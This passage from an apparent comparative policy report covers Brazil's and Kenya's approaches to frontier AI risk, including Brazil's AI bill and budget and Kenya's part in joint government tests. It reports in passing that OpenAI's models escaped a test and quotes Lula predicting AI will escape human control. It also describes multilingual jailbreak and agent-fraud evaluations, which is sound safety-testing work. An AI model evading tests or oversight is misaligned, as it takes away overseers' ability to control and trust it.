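The closest thing to a safety budget is the R$40 million (about $7 million) in the last row for a National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI, whose researchers would study the risks, security, transparency and reliability of AI. That is 0.17% of the plan, almost the same proportion as India set aside for safety, though nearly three times as much money. The percentage is slightly unfair to Brazil because more than half of the R$23 billion is credit, which borrowers have to repay. Even so, the government budgeted more than twice as much, R$85 million, for a digital advice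 service for farmers that includes a chatbot.

The drafters knew about safety institutes, because they mentioned the creation of Britain's AI Safety Institute in a survey of other countries' public spending. They chose a centre with a broader subject and did not mention dangerous capabilities in its description. Council minutes from July 2024, on the federal government's website, gov.br, describe a version of the governance section with seven actions and a method for assessing risks. The version presented that month has five actions, and its highlights do not include the method.

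Eliana Azambuja, who worked on digital policy at the science ministry, explained the approach in February 2025. She said people often associated AI with fake news and lost jobs, so the drafters had concentrated on how it could solve major national problems. *IA em Ação promove debate sobre o Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, from Serpro, the state technology company that hosted her, reports the remark. The fears she cited were not about frontier risk.

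The final plan appeared in June 2025, according to *Final Version* (2025), a notice from the national scientific computing laboratory (LNCC). By August the total had risen by R$200 million to R$23.23 billion, according to slides from the science ministry (MCTI). The increase went to public services, and the amount for regulation and governance stayed the same.

### How lawyers drafted Bill 2338

Brazil's attempt to regulate AI began in the legislature. In 2021 the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed a short bill made up mostly of principles. The Senate considered it too thin and appointed a commission of 18 legal experts to write a better one. They delivered their draft in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, so they had done most of their work before general-purpose chatbots became famous. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the draft as Bill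 2338 in May 2023.

The commission's experts came from fields such as data protection, consumer law and civil liability. They asked what people should be able to demand when AI is used to help decide whether they get a job or a benefit. The 2023 text placed few duties on providers of general-purpose systems, chiefly to document intended uses. Senators added the rules on systemic risk in 2024, after the European Union had settled similar ones in its AI Act. They passed the bill on 10 December.

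The Senate's version sorts AI systems by risk. It would ban those with excessive risk, including systems that manipulate people into harming themselves, government scoring of citizens' social behaviour, and certain kinds of predictive policing. High-risk systems, including AI used in recruitment, medical diagnosis, policing and critical infrastructure, would need safeguards such as impact assessments, tests and human oversight. Late in the negotiations, senators took social networks' recommendation algorithms off the high-risk list as a concession to opponents who saw a threat to free speech.

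The bill's tiers depend on how someone uses a system. They are poorly suited to frontier risk because the same model can both sort job applications and write malicious code. The bill therefore has separate rules for general-purpose and generative AI.

### What the bill would require of frontier developers

Developers of general-purpose AI would first have to assess its risks, including any systemic risk. If they found systemic risk, they would have to do more before offering the system commercially in Brazil: describe the model, document the tests they had used to identify and manage foreseeable risks, record the risks they could not remove, publish a summary of the training data, and try to reduce energy use.

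Documenting tests and remaining risks is close to what the ministers in Seoul wanted from companies. But the senators defined systemic risk in terms of rights, as possible adverse effects of general-purpose and generative AI with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. EU legislators tied their definition to a model's capabilities, and presume that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is capable enough to qualify. The Brazilian bill sets no such threshold, so the regulator would have to decide which models to include.

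A regulator could read the definition broadly enough to cover an engineered pandemic, which would violate the right to life, or a cyberattack on the power grid, which would deprive millions of people of basic services. But a regulator who starts from fundamental rights is more likely to look for discrimination, surveillance or manipulation, where there are already complainants and case law. Nothing in the definition would lead that regulator to ask whether a model can deceive its testers.

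Brazilian politicians also use the word "systemic" in other ways. In the Senate evaluation, systemic risks are algorithmic failures in the public health service, where mistakes could be fatal. The digital markets bill that the Chamber took up in November 2026 sets duties for companies of "systemic relevance", meaning large platforms with market power. Searching Brazilian documents for the term would therefore greatly overstate how much they cover frontier models.

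The duty to report serious incidents is probably more useful against frontier risk than the definition. Those responsible for an AI system would have to notify the authorities of threats to life, interruptions of critical infrastructure, and grave violations of rights. The duty would cover a serious AI-assisted attack on a hospital, whatever the regulator thought about systemic risk. It would do little about an incident inside a laboratory in California unless the effects reached Brazil.

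Fines would reach 2% of a group's revenue in Brazil, with a maximum of R$50 million (about $8 million when the Senate voted) per violation, which a frontier developer could treat as a business expense. The power to suspend a system would worry it more, because Brazil is a large market. *Lula alerta para risco da IA* (Emilio, 2026) cites an Ipsos survey for Google in which 71% of Brazilian adults with internet access had used an AI chatbot, compared with 62% worldwide.

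Most of the bill is about other subjects. People affected by AI would have the right to be informed and, in higher-risk cases, to get an explanation, challenge the decision and have a human review it. Companies would have to reduce discriminatory bias. Authors, musicians and publishers could refuse to let their works be used in commercial training or demand payment, which made artists some of the bill's most visible supporters. These rules may be good law, but they would not protect anyone from a frontier model that escapes its developer's control. The bill would also ban autonomous weapons, an issue that belongs to the separate debate about AI in war.

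The Senate evaluation has a similar balance. Pontes's text covers cybersecurity and testing before use, and mentions immediately suspending high-risk technologies that cause proven or potentially irreversible harm. It gives as much attention to discrimination, explainable decisions and dependence on suppliers. It uses AI in hospitals as its example of safety.

### Waiting in the Chamber of Deputies

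The bill reached the Chamber in March 2025, and a special committee took it up. That October, committee members complained in Correio Braziliense's *País segue na retaguarda da IA* (2025) that Brazil was falling behind other countries. One said generative AI had completely changed the debate since its early stages. The complaint was fair, but another round of study also took time.

On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports his reasons: the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report, other measures were blocking the agenda, and the Chamber needed to talk to the Senate first. If deputies change the bill, it must go back to the senators, so Motta wanted to agree on the text with them in advance.

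Narrower bills kept advancing, evidently because deputies found it easier to agree on familiar rights. Two weeks later, the Chamber's science committee approved a separate bill on the rights of consumers who deal with AI. It includes human review of automated decisions, deletion of personal data, and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

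Ribeiro still had the main bill in late August, during the election campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). In mid-November the Chamber was preparing to vote on the digital markets bill, which would give the competition authority more power over large platforms. Motta expected that vote to slip by a week (Vilanova, 2026, *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana*). No vote on the AI bill had been reported by then, and its duties for frontier developers were still not in force almost two years after the Senate's vote.

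The publicly stated obstacles to the bill were about timing and procedure, and the larger disputes over it have been about copyright, social media and the cost to business. The delay therefore doesn't show that deputies objected to the rules on systemic risk. Still, the warnings and incidents of 2026 did not make the bill urgent enough to overcome those obstacles.

### The G20, BRICS and the United Nations

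Brazil chaired the G20, the group of major economies, in 2024 and BRICS in 2025, which gave it influence over two international texts on AI. At the Rio de Janeiro summit in November 2024, the G20 leaders linked AI to inclusion, development and work. They listed safety and human oversight among the issues governments should address, alongside privacy, bias, transparency and human rights. They also recognised the United Nations' role in AI cooperation. The United States and China both accepted this text, which helps explain why its wording is general.

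The BRICS leaders went into more detail in Rio the following July, in a statement devoted to AI governance. They placed the UN at its centre and defended each country's right to regulate AI under its own laws. They wanted open-source cooperation, fair access to technology, protection for workers and copyright holders, and help for developing countries. They acknowledged risks but did not set capability thresholds or ask frontier developers for tests before release. Brazil, as host, may not have chosen all of these omissions, and the same may be true of India and its BRICS declaration a year later.

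Lula himself had already made the case for the UN at the General Assembly in September 2024, when he criticised the concentration of knowledge in a few hands and asked for an intergovernmental system in which every state had a seat. In June 2026 he made the same argument in France at a meeting of the G7, a group of rich democracies. Inversor Latam's *Lula pide la gobernanza multilateral de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) reports that he linked multilateral governance to digital sovereignty, by which he meant that countries should be able to choose their own technological path.

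Brazil has a practical reason for this preference. The host of an invitation-only summit writes the first draft, while in the General Assembly Brazil has one vote, like the United States, and decades of experience in building majorities. The UN is slow, and Assembly votes don't bind companies or major powers. A Brazilian official could reasonably accept those weaknesses if the alternative was rules from London or Washington. The delay is more harmful, though, when a danger might grow within months.

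Digital sovereignty was also Brazil's theme at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. IANS's *Brazil unveils AI strategy focused on social inclusion, digital sovereignty* (2026) describes a panel where science minister Luciana Santos and other officials presented policies for health care, education and public services. Brazil's government, which had signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, did not raise severe risk again in New Delhi.

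### Lula's "monster"

Lula made his best-known remark on AI on 25 June 2026, at a ceremony in Três Lagoas, in the state of Mato Grosso do Sul, where the state-controlled oil company Petrobras was resuming work on an unfinished fertiliser factory. According to Emilio, he said his intuition was that AI was "a monster that will escape the knowledge of human beings" and would regulate itself. He added that AI would soon no longer need people, who would then have lost control of something they had created.

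Headlines, including the one on R7's *Lula diz que inteligência artificial é ‘um monstro’* (2026), replaced "knowledge" with "control". This altered Lula's wording more than his meaning, because he spoke of losing control moments later. His remark was about frontier risk in the strict sense. It went further than most scientific warnings, since he said loss of control would happen, while Bengio and colleagues treat it as a possibility whose likelihood experts dispute.

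In the rest of the passage, Lula said he preferred to deal with human intelligence. He said people needed feeling and solidarity and must not turn into algorithms, which have no heart and do not reach out to those in need. R7 adds that he called for training in strategic fields. The published accounts of the speech do not mention any demand for tests, limits on frontier models or faster work on the bill. He cited intuition, and neither report mentions a study or an adviser.

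Lula's earlier warnings were about people using AI to deceive voters. In June 2025, as he received an honorary doctorate from a university in Paris, he asked what an election campaign would be like with AI. Correio Braziliense (2025) reports that he was worried about manipulation and wanted global governance to combat disinformation. Brazil had good reason to worry, since false claims about its voting machines had preceded the attack on government buildings in Brasília in January 2023. Within a year of the speech, Lula's warnings had shifted to AI acting on its own.

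Two speeches are too few to establish a lasting change of mind. But Lula was not simply reacting to the incidents behind the autumn appeals, because OpenAI did not disclose until July that its models had escaped a test. Anthropic had begun calling for a global pause in June, so the idea of losing control was already in the news, though it is unclear whether he got it from that coverage.

### More computing power, and no signature

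In August Lula announced the R$2.3 billion in AI investment, as reported in Veja's *Lula anuncia investimentos de R$ 2,3 bilhões em inteligência artificial* (2026). According to the trade publication CDO Magazine, the government expects a new supercomputer to start work by the end of 2027 and cooperation with Chinese companies to begin in July of that year. The magazine also reports that Brazil and Spain will develop chips based on RISC-V, an open design that any manufacturer can use, and that a Brazilian cloud service is planned.

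This contrasts sharply with the speech in Três Lagoas but does not necessarily contradict it. Nobody expects a Brazilian supercomputer to produce the world's most capable model, so it adds little to the risk of losing control. A government that expects AI to become powerful may also want its own experts and machines so that it does not depend entirely on foreign companies. Lula's government acted on its concern about dependence by signing contracts, but no comparable measure followed from his prediction about control.

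Esther Dweck, the minister for management and innovation in public services, had given the official reason for the computer in June, calling it an attempt to strengthen digital sovereignty. She was speaking at the signing of a digital partnership with the EU that covers AI governance, data protection, chips and high-performance computing. Cunha (2026) notes in *Brasil e UE firmam parceria para cooperação em governança de inteligência artificial* that both sides hoped to reduce their dependence on foreign chips and cloud services, where American companies dominate. The EU had similar partnerships with only four other countries, all rich.

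By September this dependence looked less theoretical. Folha de S.Paulo's *Pedido de freio no desenvolvimento de IA por big techs aprofunda disputa* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump had blocked the release of an Anthropic model outside the United States. A Brazilian hospital or bank that relied on such a model could lose access through a decision in which Brazil had no say. This gives Brazil a clear material stake in frontier AI, but the remedy it suggests is a domestic or open alternative, since safety tests would not restore the service.

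The sharpest Brazilian criticism of a slowdown comes from Caetano Penna in the same article. He directs CGEE, a research centre that helped the science ministry with the 2024 plan. He compared the proposal to nuclear non-proliferation, in which countries that already have the weapons write the treaties and call this security for humanity. He feared that half a dozen companies from two countries would make the rules while everyone bore the effects, and that outside researchers might lose access to new work. He suggested that Brazil raise the subject at the G20, the UN or the new Chinese-led AI organisation.

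The comparison carries particular weight in Brazil, which refused for decades to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the treaty discriminatory, then joined in 1998. The treaty preserved the privileges of the nuclear powers but also probably kept the number of nuclear states low, and Brazilian diplomats can draw either lesson from that history. Penna was giving his own opinion, and the government has not adopted it as a formal position on pacing.

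A week after Penna's comments, Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control without Brazil. Brazil's preference for the UN is a poor explanation for its absence, because the Call left any new institution to the UN's members. Brazil could have signed without abandoning anything Lula had told the G7. Its diplomats may have distrusted a text from a mostly European group, but their reasons are not public.

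Brazil could be among the unnamed countries that joined later, but there is no public evidence that it signed. It was not among the first signatories of the Paris Call in November either.

### A safety centre that has not opened

Brazil has no working AI safety institute. The closest equivalent is the transparency centre in the 2024 plan. The government intended to establish the centre within 120 days and publish a study of AI risks six months later. If the 120 days began when the plan was presented, the centre was due in late November 2024. In August 2026 it was still only planned, though the Federal University of Minas Gerais was now due to run it.

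A table on gov.br shows that by April 2025 the government expected the national science fund to provide the full R$40 million in grants, so lack of a budget line does not explain the delay. The money belongs to a programme whose aims, listed in another gov.br document, include Portuguese language models, less foreign dependence and control over public data. One aim concerns rules for ethical, responsible and trustworthy AI. The centre will probably have to compete for attention with much larger projects.

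If the centre opens, it could take on frontier work, since its subject includes risks and security and a university can hire researchers more freely than a ministry, but its name suggests other priorities. The methods for checking whether an algorithm that decides who receives a benefit is transparent and fair would not show whether a general-purpose model can help someone make a nerve agent.

The Brazilian Center for International Relations (CEBRI), a think tank, has proposed an institute closer to the foreign ones. *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* describes an independently governed technical and advisory body that would involve government, companies, universities and civil society. The proposal draws on the first institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan and elsewhere. It would give Brazil a body that could work with them, without creating another regulator.

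Even this proposal reflects doubts about the frontier agenda. CEBRI added "opportunities" to the name partly out of growing concern that talk of existential threats exaggerates the risks and undervalues the technology. It cited the change of tone in Paris and the new name of Britain's institute. But the British institute kept testing frontier models after it was renamed, so the new name is weak evidence that its concerns had faded.

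### Rights law, sovereignty or frontier research?

Brazil's bill came mainly from rights law. Lawyers wrote the first draft, the bill defines its most relevant category in terms of fundamental rights, and the data protection authority would coordinate enforcement. In July 2024 that authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, under threat of daily fines. It lifted the order at the end of August after the company agreed to changes. Brazil thus imposed a binding privacy duty on a leading American developer while it had no rule about dangerous capabilities.

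Sovereignty explains the spending better. It is a theme of the 2024 plan, the European partnership and the August announcement, and Brazilian academics have also judged policy by it. Farias da Costa and Gaspar, who research technology policy in the BRICS countries, traced the plan's finances to assess how far it supports sovereignty in AI. Protecting rights can also conflict with promoting sovereignty, because strict duties may burden the Brazilian developers whom the plan is supposed to help.

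Frontier-risk research had some influence. Brazil nominated a computer scientist to the panel that advised on the first international safety report, and the bill's rules for general-purpose AI would probably not exist without the wider debate on powerful models. However, those rules seem to have reached Brazil mostly through European legislation, and senators reframed them in terms of rights. This is a form of epistemic diffusion, but the experts who spread the idea were more often lawyers than people who test models.

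Lula's speech fits least well with the rest. It directly addressed loss of control, which neither sovereignty nor rights law required him to raise. But he presented the concern as a personal intuition, and his ministers did not build a policy on it.

### Brazil on the five signs

| Sign | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signs a statement on the risks | Bletchley in 2023; absent from Seoul's statement and from the launch of both 2026 appeals | Once |
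| Names the risks at home | Systemic risk in the Senate's bill, defined through fundamental rights; little in the 2024 plan | Weak |
| Creates a responsible body | Transparency centre still only planned in August 2026 | No |
| Gives it staff and money | R$40 million set aside, with no working centre to spend it | Weak |
| Imposes duties on developers | Approved by the Senate, awaiting a vote in the Chamber | Not yet |

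Lula's warning does not count towards the second sign because officials cannot enforce or cite a remark at a ceremony as they can a policy document. Someone who gives more weight to a president's words would score Brazil higher on this sign than India, whose guidelines mention loss of control in a calmer and more durable form.

The last row could change quickly. If the Chamber passed the Senate's text and Lula or his successor signed it, Brazil would have legal duties for frontier developers, which India lacks. The data protection authority would then have to judge whether a company's tests were adequate, though the authority's experience is in privacy and the centre that might have advised it has not opened.

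## Kenya: safety network member and signatory of the 2026 appeal

Kenya belongs to the main international network of government bodies that test advanced AI models, which India and Brazil have not joined. Kenyan researchers have written test tasks for AI agents and checked models' answers in Swahili. President William Ruto signed the Call for Control at its launch. Kenya's domestic record is thinner, as the government was still drafting its AI policy in September 2026 and it is unclear whether the Kenyan safety institute that foreign researchers mention exists as an institution.

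### How Kenya joined the network

Kenya was not among the governments that agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to start a network of AI safety institutes. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the US secretaries of commerce and state, Gina Raimondo and Antony Blinken, announced Kenya as the last founding member that September. Italy and Germany, which had signed the Seoul statement, did not join. Neither Kenya nor Australia had yet said whether it would create an institute.

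The invitation came four months after Ruto's state visit to Washington and three months after the United States designated Kenya a major non-NATO ally. The American government also had a reason to want an African member, since a network of rich countries could easily look like an exclusive club. CSIS thought developing countries might notice risks that the other members had missed. But it also suggested that future members should first demonstrate a minimum level of expertise, a requirement Kenya might not have met in 2024.

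The ten founding members met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. They agreed to work together on safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and wider inclusion. According to a fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Commerce, they also announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The named contributors were the United States, Australia, South Korea and several foundations. The U.S. share was to go through USAID, the aid agency that the Trump administration dismantled the following year.

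Membership involves no published legal duties. CSIS says the network decides by consensus or by letting members opt in, so a government can choose how much staff time to contribute. This lets a country with few specialists see how others test models without committing much of their time.

Philip Thigo, Ruto's special envoy on technology, represented Kenya. *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, a report by the state broadcaster KBC, quotes him as hoping the network would "avoid fragmented governance that could hold back innovation". The American fact sheet includes a similar hope, to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". Partners often share talking points at a launch, so the similar wording proves little about Kenya's motives, but the statement is poor evidence of a separate Kenyan view.

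### Three joint tests

The network had finished a pilot test before the San Francisco meeting, in which American, British and Singaporean specialists tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, invented answers and ability in several languages. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded every member's published role in this and the two later exercises. They note that the model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba, and they found no documented African role in the analysis.

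Kenya had a definite role in the next exercise, in February 2025, which tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. Singapore's institute gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to about 700 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts dealt with privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Another model scored the answers, and speakers of each language then checked the scores. Kenyan researchers checked the Kiswahili scores and wrote the section on that language.

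*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Kiswahili and several other languages, models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. Adan and colleagues add that the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points. A buyer in Nairobi who relied on English-language tests could therefore choose a much less safe model without knowing it.

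In July 2025 the network's members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools an agent would need to carry them out. An agent passed a malicious task only if it refused to do any part of it.

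In the automatic scoring, models acting as judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge, and the gap was generally widest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Without Kenya's Kiswahili speakers, the other institutes would have had little way of knowing how far to trust their own results.

Adan and colleagues still class Kenya's part in both exercises as "extractive collaboration", because institutes elsewhere set the scoring rules and ran the models. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the agent exercise's design without leading it, only Kenya's has no record of running a model. The label seems harsh, since Kenyan staff are credited as co-authors and brought in risks that matter in Kenya, and Canada, a rich country, has no recorded model runs either. The published reports may also omit some of Kenya's work. But on the available record,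 Kenya could not repeat the test by itself when a developer released a new model.

The exercises also only partly addressed frontier risk. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) praise Kenya's Kiswahili agent material as methodologically serious but warn that it does not show that Kiswahili safety has been assessed, since fraud and data leaks are different problems from harmful content and jailbreaks. The earlier exercise did cover jailbreaks, so the gap is narrower than they suggest. Neither exercise tested for help with biological weapons or for loss of control. The cybersecurity tests, whose records Kenya helped to analyse, came closest to frontier risk.

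### The network's change of name

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year. Britain became coordinator. The United States, the network's first chair, remained a member but had not taken part in the agent exercise.

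The network's work changed less than its name. In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed a guide for outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, comparing results and drawing out what a model can do. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AISI, lists Kenya as a member but credits the accompanying papers only to Singapore, Canada and France. The French paper covers what to test first when money and computing power are short, which is more of a problem for Kenya than for France.

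Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after the one in July 2025. Kenya's documented testing was therefore more than a year old when Ruto signed the Call.

### Does Kenya have a safety institute?

Membership of the network doesn't establish that Kenya has a safety institute, because the reports on the joint tests describe the participants as safety institutes and "government mandated offices" without identifying which are which. Adan and colleagues refer to "Kenya AISI" and describe it as having a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly recorded computing power of its own. They cite no law, budget or official document for this. Adan and Wiaterek both work at the Centre for AI Security and Access, which has discussed a partnership with the envoy's staff, so they may know the team personally.

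Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025), however, stated two months after the agent exercise that Africa still had no dedicated AI safety centre or institute. A summary of the University of Cape Town's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* agrees that no African country hosts one, but includes Kenya among five with meaningful AI safety activity.

The same four people, apparently the Kenyan participants, are listed as contributors to both test reports. Two of them also co-wrote *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026), which gives their employers. One lists a private technology company and the Action Lab, a unit that works with the envoy's office. The other lists only a private company. Neither mentions a Kenyan safety institute.

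"Kenya AISI" is most likely a small team around the envoy's office, partly drawn from private firms, which acts as Kenya's institute when the network needs one. The fraud tasks show that such a team can do useful work, but no published account lists a founding law, director or budget for it. CSIS estimates that in 2024 the established institutes typically had 20 to 30 staff and about $10 million a year.

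### The AI strategy and the unfinished policy

Kenya's ICT ministry launched the *Kenya AI Strategy 2025 2030* (2025) in March 2025, four months after the San Francisco meeting. Opoku, in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, lists its three pillars as infrastructure (including 5G networks, local data centres and green energy to run them), data, and research on AI models suited to Kenya. Governance, skills, investment and ethics support all three. The priority sectors include health care, farming, education, small businesses and security.

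The OECD's summary adds that the strategy includes mechanisms for AI risk and safety, but that phrase is too broad to be good evidence of concern about severe harm. The strategy's structure is more informative. Its drafters made data centres and datasets priorities, but not the testing of advanced models. They could have included testing, since they started work in April 2024 and finished after Kenya had joined the network.

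Binding rules are further off. Kenya is drafting a policy on AI and emerging technologies, but a policy alone would not oblige any developer to test a model. According to iAfrica, a committee that includes officials and KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy group, was to finish the policy by June 2026, and its members' fields include AI safety. The committee missed that date, and Kimaiyo (2026), in *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*, reports that officials were still validating a draft in September. The draft needed approval from the ministry's leaders before the public could comment. The article does not mention an AI bill, and it is unclear whether one is making progress in parliament.

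Kenya's communications regulator has set up a sandbox where it supervises companies testing new AI applications. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* calls the sandbox and Kenya's membership in the safety network encouraging first steps, but says the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems.

Discussion of severe risk has nonetheless reached Kenyan officials. The draft policy came up at a meeting at Daystar University where researchers presented the 2026 edition of the international safety report. Emmanuel Kata of the government's ICT Security Directorate told the audience that AI was growing fast and "the threats are also growing at an equal pace". Kimaiyo's article appeared eleven days before the Call for Control launched.

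### Philip Thigo and the envoy's office

Thigo joined the UN's 39-member advisory body on AI in October 2023, and Ruto made him special envoy in March 2024. ECOSOC (2025) describes his background as technology and public policy, and says he was the founding Africa director of an American business school. His office belongs to both the presidency and the foreign affairs department. Opoku considers this the key to Kenya's influence, because most African governments send generalist diplomats to technical negotiations.

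Thigo spoke in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 at the launch of a research network on AI safety in developing countries. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) summarises him as calling Kenya the only Global South member of the institutes' network. This is correct if the Global South excludes Singapore, which belongs to the Group of 77. He considered it unacceptable to exclude the countries that bear much of the harm.

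His idea of safety was very broad, including bias, disinformation, water use and other environmental damage. He also worried that Kenyans were using a chatbot for companionship. He did not mention biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control, but several of his demands would also help with those risks. He wanted researchers in developing countries to have computing power and practice in attacking models to find their flaws, and he pointed out that evaluators need access to the models. He also objected to a handful of institutions deciding which risks to measure, the same objection Adan and colleagues later made about Kenya's own position in the joint tests.

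Three weeks earlier, Thigo's office had hosted a forum in Nairobi with Microsoft, the Indian High Commission and others to prepare for the New Delhi summit. The Office of the Special Envoy on Technology's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) reports that participants generally agreed discussion should move "away from being predominantly risk-centric" and towards practical results. *Global South voices can shape artificial intelligence agenda* (2026), an article in The Standard by one of the forum's conveners, makes the same case and states that almost 150 Kenyans, led by the ICT minister, were expected in New Delhi.

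The rest of the newsletter covers 3,000 advanced Nvidia chips that the company Cassava plans to install in Kenya, a local cloud region with Oracle, an Indian payment system and a food trade fair. Officials had chosen to pursue 17 of 40 possible uses of AI, and "trust and safety" was one of several headings. The item most directly about AI safety is the conversation with the Centre for AI Security and Access about a planned prize. Safety is a real but small part of the envoy's work, and investment takes up far more space.

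### Foreign ties or national interest?

Eight months after that newsletter, Ruto signed an appeal devoted entirely to the risks of frontier models. One interpretation is that Kenya's position depends on a few officials and their friends in Washington and London. The American government announced Kenya's membership, British and Singaporean institutes ran its tests, and Thigo appears at nearly every stage. The British High Commissioner praised Britain's partnership with Kenya on AI safety at the Daystar meeting. Kenya also had a representative among the advisers to the 2025 international safety report, according to Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*. Such contacts give officials early access to foreign expertise.

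American and British influence does not explain the signature itself well, however. Neither country was on the Call's launch list, and the Trump administration had openly rejected international controls, so Kenya would not have signed if it had been following Washington.

Finland is a more plausible influence. President Alexander Stubb, one of the Call's two initiators, had earlier made a state visit to Kenya. In January the Finnish ambassador and Thigo's office agreed to meet more often and seek closer partnerships. The recorded topics were companies, research and technology diplomacy, not frontier risk. The link to the Call is therefore circumstantial. It might explain why Kenya received an early invitation, but it does not show why Ruto accepted.

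Defenders of the national-interest view can point to Kenya's consistency. It signed all four summit texts, the first before Ruto had a technology envoy. Opoku adds that Kenya co-sponsored the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in March 2024 and proposed one on AI's environmental effects, which the UN Environment Assembly adopted in Nairobi in December 2025. He calls this "deliberate, strategic positioning". His article is admiring, and most of its evidence consists of memberships, resolutions and awards. These show that Kenya wanted influence over AI rules, which is also a national interest, but they are weak evidence of how seriously it takes severe harm.

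Kenya's mobile payments give it a more concrete stake. M-PESA has 34 million Kenyan customers, and by some measures the value of its transactions approaches half of annual GDP. An AI agent that could impersonate relatives or bank staff at scale would threaten a system that most Kenyan families use. Kenya contributed tasks on this kind of fraud in 2025. Ordinary fraud falls short of frontier risk, but the same models and skills could be used in a large attack on the payment system, so concern about fraud leads to the cybersecurity part of the frontier agenda.

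The Call also offered something Thigo had asked for, because its provisions on access for evaluators and shared expertise could benefit Kenya's researchers. Signing had few drawbacks and was potentially useful for a government that imports its models and cannot test them alone.

Thigo has also sought access to the companies. Citizen Digital's *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation* reports that he discussed using frontier AI in Kenya with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elizabeth Kelly, who runs the company's work on beneficial uses. Kelly directed the US AI Safety Institute when Kenya joined the network, so Kenya's contact with her continued after the American government changed course. Kenya wants both the companies' products and more control over them. These aims are compatible, but the government could be reluctant to impose duties on a company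 it is courting.

### What one official can change

Thigo's career suggests that one well-placed official can quickly change a country's foreign policy on AI. Kenya joined the network within eight months of his appointment, without a finished strategy or an established institute. Joining required an invitation, the president's consent and a few capable researchers. An envoy who reports to the president can arrange these without waiting for parliament or a budget.

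His effect at home is harder to see. The ICT ministry wrote the strategy, and its priorities look much like those of countries without such an envoy. The AI policy fell behind schedule even though his Action Lab was helping to prepare it. Laws and permanent budgets need the agreement of ministries and legislators who have other concerns and won't agree just because he is well regarded abroad.

Thigo probably influenced how often Kenya was invited and how well it was prepared, more than whether it was willing to take part. Kenya's presence at Bletchley shows that the government was interested before it created his post, and only Ruto could decide to put his own name on the Call. Even so, the arrangement is fragile, because Kenya is due to hold a general election in August 2027 and a new president could drop an envoy far more easily than abolish an institute founded by law.

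### Kenya on the five signs

| Sign | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signs a statement on the risks | Bletchley, Seoul and the Call for Control | Yes |
| Names the risks at home | General mechanisms for AI risk and safety in the 2025 strategy; policy still a draft in September 2026 | Weak |
| Creates a responsible body | Envoy's office and a small testing team, with no published legal basis | Partly |
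| Gives it staff and money | Four credited researchers; no published budget or computing power of its own | Weak |
| Imposes duties on developers | No evidence of duties concerning frontier risk | None found |

Kenya shows the first sign more clearly than India and Brazil because it signed again in 2026, after the wording had moved from general concern to compulsory testing. The third sign is the most debatable. Kenya's team lacks the public budget and official launch notice that India's institute has, but its researchers have helped to test how AI agents respond to criminal requests and to analyse how they perform in cyberattacks. That work is closer to frontier risk than most of what India's institute has funded.

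## Indonesia: signatures abroad and AI rules at home

Like Kenya, Indonesia signed the two summit texts that dealt with frontier risk, at Bletchley in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. It did not join the network of government testers, and it was not on the launch list of either appeal in autumn 2026. By late November 2026 it had no AI law and no safety institute, and a presidential regulation planned for September 2025 was still a draft. But during 2026 its leaders began to worry publicly about AI agents that act without human approval.

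### A strategy to 2045 and a roadmap to 2029

The government published its national AI strategy in August 2020. It runs to 2045, the centenary of independence, and has five priority sectors: health care, bureaucratic reform, education and research, food security, and transport and smart cities. Ethics is one of four supporting areas, alongside skills, data infrastructure and industrial research. GovInsider's *Indonesia unveils national AI roadmap* reports that the strategy struggled to keep up with generative AI after late 2022.

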